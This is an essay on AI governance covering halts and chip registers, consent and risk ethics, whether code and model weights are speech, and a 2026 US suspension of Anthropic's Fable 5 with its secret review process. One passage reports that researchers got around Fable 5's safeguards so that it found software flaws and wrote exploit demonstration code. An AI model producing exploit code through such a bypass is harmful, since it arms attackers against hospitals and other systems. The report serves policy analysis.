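Barnett warns that a government that waits until it is convinced of the danger may no longer be able to impose a halt. A halt depends on finding most of the world's advanced chips, on large models needing many of them, and on no dangerous model already being in circulation. Each of these conditions could change while the government waits.

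Some of the changes are reversible. A country that refuses inspectors could admit them later, and a government could reduce the political influence of AI companies. It would be hard to recover chips that had spread around the world, or to withdraw AI that businesses had come to depend on. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in training methods or to contain a dangerous model after its release.

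This is an argument from option value, but here waiting reduces the government's choices. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will later need a halt worth $1 trillion, and that they can impose it only if they start tracking chips now. The ability to impose a halt is then worth $50 billion today. A register of chips would probably cost far less, so even a government that expects never to use it should consider setting one up.

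The same reasoning does not justify the halt itself, because governments can preserve the option to halt by tracking new chips, keeping chip production concentrated and practising inspections while companies continue to train models. Barnett goes further and argues that a government may lose this option if it lets anyone develop a catastrophically dangerous model. Since nobody knows in advance which training run will produce one, preserving the option could require stopping almost all frontier development now, which would mean giving up nearly as much as in a halt.

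## Consent, liberty and the authority to restrict

A government can justify a register of chips, or even a halt to development, by weighing expected gains against losses. But some people object to a risk because they never consented to it, whatever the balance of gains and losses. A neighbour who borrows a car without permission wrongs its owner, even if he returns it undamaged with a full tank. Similarly, a developer whose model exposes eight billion people to a small chance of death may wrong them, even if most of them can expect to gain. On this view, the lack of consent is itself a reason to restrict the model.

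### When one person may put another at risk

Nobody could live by a rule against imposing any risk on others without their consent. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and a cook may set fire to a block of flats. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who gave individual rights great weight, discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If injuring someone violates their rights, it is hard to say how small the chance of injury must be for the risk to be acceptable.

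Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they hurt. Compensation can cover a dented car, but it cannot make up for a death, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive it. He also thought that a society that bans a risky activity may owe compensation to the people it restricts. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive and has to pay for taxis. By the same reasoning, a government that switches off a model might owe help to a small clinic that relied on it. The developer's claim for lost profit would be weaker, because Nozick was concerned with ordinary activities that people need for a normal life.

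The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), presumes that people may not put others at risk. He makes an exception if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other but all benefit from being able to drive, and people who never drive still benefit from lorries delivering their food.

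Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), asks whether a policy can be justified to each person separately. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine offers every child better prospects, but about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had. Frick judges policies by each person's prospects beforehand, since judging by the worst outcome would forbid many ordinary and useful risks.

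However, he holds that a government may not draw lots to choose someone for a fatal medical experiment, even if the resulting cure would improve everyone's chances, because once the lots are drawn it would have to justify the killing to a known victim. Similarly, a developer that learns which hospitals criminals are about to attack with its model cannot appeal to the low odds those hospitals faced at the start.

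These approaches can lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose a model is worth $1,000 a year to each of 3 billion users and nothing to the other 5 billion people. It also gives everyone an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying that year, which costs each person $100 if a life is worth $10 million.

| Basis for the decision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Release | Benefits of $3 trillion exceed expected losses of $0.8 trillion |
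| Each person's prospects beforehand | Release | A ban costs each user $900, while release costs each non-user $100 |
| Each person's fate afterwards | No release | About 80,000 people die, and a ban costs no user anything comparable |
| Hansson's fair exchange | No release yet | Non-users bear a risk and get nothing for it |

If the users paid every non-user $100, each user would pay about $167 and still be $733 better off. Since that option exists, non-users can reasonably reject a release without payment. Frick's and Hansson's approaches would then both favour release with payment. Someone who judges by how each person actually ends up would still object, but by the same reasoning would have to object to motorways.

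The example assumes separate deaths. If the risk were instead a 1 in 100,000 chance of one catastrophe that killed everybody, the most likely result would be no deaths, so considering the fate of known or expected victims would be less helpful.

### People who never use AI

A farmer without internet access could share in the exchange if AI led to cheaper medicines or better crops that reached her village. But a new model poses risks immediately, while most of these benefits are still only promised. The exchange is also less mutual than in driving, since she does nothing that puts the developer's staff in similar danger.

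Developers and governments could make the exchange fairer by paying for defences in places that get few of the benefits. So far, access to the best defensive tools has been uneven. In early June 2026, Anthropic extended its restricted Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The extension presumably left out most countries, although criminals can attack hospitals in any country.

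Elections are the closest a whole population can come to giving consent. A legislature can accept a risk on its citizens' behalf, as it does when it approves a nuclear power station, but foreigners exposed to the same risk have no vote. This is a reason to seek international agreement on risks that cross borders. A lack of consent does not give each person a veto, however, because patients who want new treatments have not consented to a ban either. Consent therefore supports limits on serious, one-sided risks better than it supports a general halt.

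### Freedom to research, trade and use tools

People have a claim to study what interests them, sell what they make and use a tool without explaining why. These freedoms matter even when people produce nothing valuable with them. A restriction also burdens honest users because of what a few criminals might do. The claim is strongest for someone who runs an old, weak model on a home computer. It is weaker for a company whose experiments might break into other people's systems, just as a chemist's freedom to study poisons does not extend to storing nerve gas in a flat.

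Montana's Right to Compute Act gave some of these freedoms legal protection in 2025. It requires state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, so its sponsors evidently considered some safety rules compatible with liberty.

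A requirement to guard dangerous model weights would probably meet Montana's standard. A low limit on all training would be less likely to meet it, because it would also stop harmless research. The act does not bind the federal government, and a later legislature could repeal it.

### Software as speech

American courts have considered whether software is speech mainly in disputes about encryption and copyright. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the export rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because programmers explain ideas to each other in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and the rules made them ask permission before publishing encryption code.

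The court objected in particular to the officials' discretion to refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

The decision has no legal force. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and that the government let Bernstein publish before the larger panel ruled. Other courts have still adopted much of the decision's reasoning.

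In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), film studios had sued over a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that code can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven. But the court upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did. Such a law must still have a substantial purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, but it faces an easier test than a law that targets the content of speech, which must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

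Neither case decided whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein argues that they generally are not, because even an expert cannot read billions of numbers, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. Researchers do learn about a model from its weights, but he cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who answered this kind of argument by saying that a padlock does not become speech just because handing it to someone is a good way to show how it works.

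Rozenshtein accepts that users may have rights of their own. A government could not freely ban a video game just because nobody can read its program file. A limit on publishing weights might therefore be easier to defend than an order that stops people from using a model online to write and learn.

Courts have said even less about training. Running thousands of chips is conduct, but a rule about equipment can still restrict speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. The same concern would arise if officials used a limit on training against developers whose models expressed unwelcome opinions. A rule requiring every developer to isolate dangerous tests would be more like a fire code for printing plants.

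### What a model says and what it does

Before Corley, the same court had considered software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that the signals were not protected speech when people used them this way, though they might be for someone who treated them as advice.

An AI model's answer about tax policy resembles advice, because a person reads it and decides what to think. A command that an AI agent sends to a hospital's server doesn't inform anyone, so a rule against it restricts an act. The line between speech and action is less clear for instructions on making a pathogen, which a person can learn from and also use to kill. The judges in Corley noted that courts had denied protection to instructions for building an explosive but protected instructions for a dangerous sex act.

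A rule is therefore easier to defend if it covers only detailed help with a serious crime. A ban on discussing viruses or criticising a minister would restrict ideas.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Freifeld reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

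Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on foreign access to both models. He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain them. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

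The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter.

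If those tests were sound, the reported technique added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the technique that Amazon had found. Anthropic also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader way around the safeguards eventually.

Loveless suggests an argument for acting quickly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials feared that foreigners could unlock dangerous cyber abilities, it was more cautious to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. The argument for speed would be stronger if foreigners had been about to copy the weights, not just use the models online.

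At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the order, and that the rules did not require them to.

It is doubtful that export law covers online access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers but not the weights, and that officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rules on access by foreigners inside the United States do not cover machine-readable programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct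 source code from them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, while Anthropic negotiated instead.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

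Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter said Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations. These terms went well beyond repairing the reported flaw. They may improve safety, but the two sides agreed them while the company's best products were switched off, and did so in private, so other developers have little idea what they might have to promise.

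### Voluntary review with secret criteria

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose.

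The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing and gives developers no rights they can enforce against the government. In August, De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House intended to keep the resulting framework secret. The criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with early access were also unpublished.

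After the Fable 5 suspension, a developer had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse a review. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the executive order's process. That makes the review something like a condition of release, but without the public rules that usually accompany one.

Secrecy also makes abuse hard to rule out. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This does not show that the June order was retaliation, since officials had a reported security flaw to investigate. But clear criteria would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating Anthropic like any other developer.

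### The safeguards critics ask for

A developer cannot obey a standard it has never seen, and customers cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence or dislike. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to Sam Liccardo's office's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The Atlantic Council and De Mooy propose similar remedies:

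| Safeguard | Problem in the Fable 5 case | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No public standard separated a minor flaw from an emergency | State which abilities trigger review and how severe a danger must be, while keeping sensitive test methods secret |
| Time limits | The order applied "until further notice" | Emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence |
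| Reasons | Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details | A written finding, which goes to Congress within 48 hours |
| Appeal | The company had to negotiate with the department that issued the order | An appeal to another authority, with as much of the evidence as security allows |

De Mooy compares published criteria with older encryption rules, which specified key lengths publicly while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A developer could aim to stay just below a public threshold, so officials would still need some unpublished tests and the power to update the criteria. Withholding those tests would involve much less secrecy than hiding the threshold.

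De Mooy would let a model go on sale if the review period ran out without a decision. This would stop officials from delaying a product indefinitely, but a dangerous one could go on sale because the agency was short of staff. The period should therefore begin only when the developer has provided everything needed for the tests, and officials should be able to extend it if they can justify the extension to an independent body.

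The Atlantic Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a model. That requirement is too strict for a model that could help start an epidemic, because the government couldn't act until the harm was under way. Officials should be able to act on strong evidence of a grave risk. They could suspend the model immediately for a few days, but would have to justify a longer order to a judge. Anthropic's draft bill also gives a judge the final say.

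The Supreme Court required something similar of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and then either allow the film or go to court, where the censor bore the burden of proof. Some AI models can do far more damage than films, but the case shows that approval before release can coexist with quick judicial review.

### Capture by the firms under review

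Regulators may come to serve the companies they oversee. An early draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version allows 30. This is evidence of lobbying but not necessarily of capture, because 30 days may be a sensible compromise. After the suspension, Anthropic began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies know the subject well, but they also have an interest in a scale under which few jailbreaks would lead to a recall.

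Established companies can also gain from strict rules. A security consultant told TechTarget that large developers can handle a review more easily than small ones. A review that costs $10 million would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million. A government can reduce this advantage by reviewing only the most capable models and paying for the tests itself.

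The Fable 5 case is also evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture, since the government shut down one of the largest developers days after approving its product. Favouritism between large companies may be a greater danger than regulation that favours all of them. A rival could report a flaw to delay a competitor, and officials with wide discretion could choose which reports to act on. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the June order. Kessler would not confirm this, but denied that the order was based on a phone call. Tests that apply the same standard to every comparable model would make it harder to use such reports against a competitor.

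### Power in a few hands

Approval can concentrate power even if officials are honest. An organisation on the approved list can find and repair its software flaws months before others, and may get a head start over its competitors. De Mooy warns that researchers, small firms and civil society groups may never have the influence to get on the list. Public eligibility rules and reserved places for small hospitals and local utilities would help. The executive order tells officials to give such organisations easier access to advanced cyber tools where appropriate.

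The state may gain the most. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and under the executive order it sees the most capable hacking models before most defenders do. It also decides which models need review. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but outsiders have not seen those limits and so cannot judge them. An analysis on Mondaq argues that the government wants unrestricted use of AI while it curtails access abroad.

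The same problem arises when developers make the decision. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview before any official did, and people outside the company could not vote on the choice or appeal it. Releasing every model to everyone would spread power more widely, but some of it would go to criminals and hostile states. A government restriction can be the more accountable choice, provided courts and voters can see what officials are doing.

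The Atlantic Council suggests having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, evaluate models. The export-control bureau could then restrict a model only on the basis of the centre's written finding. Both bodies belong to the same department, so a determined commerce secretary could still press them to agree. The centre also lacked money and a confirmed director when the proposal appeared, and De Mooy writes that the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.
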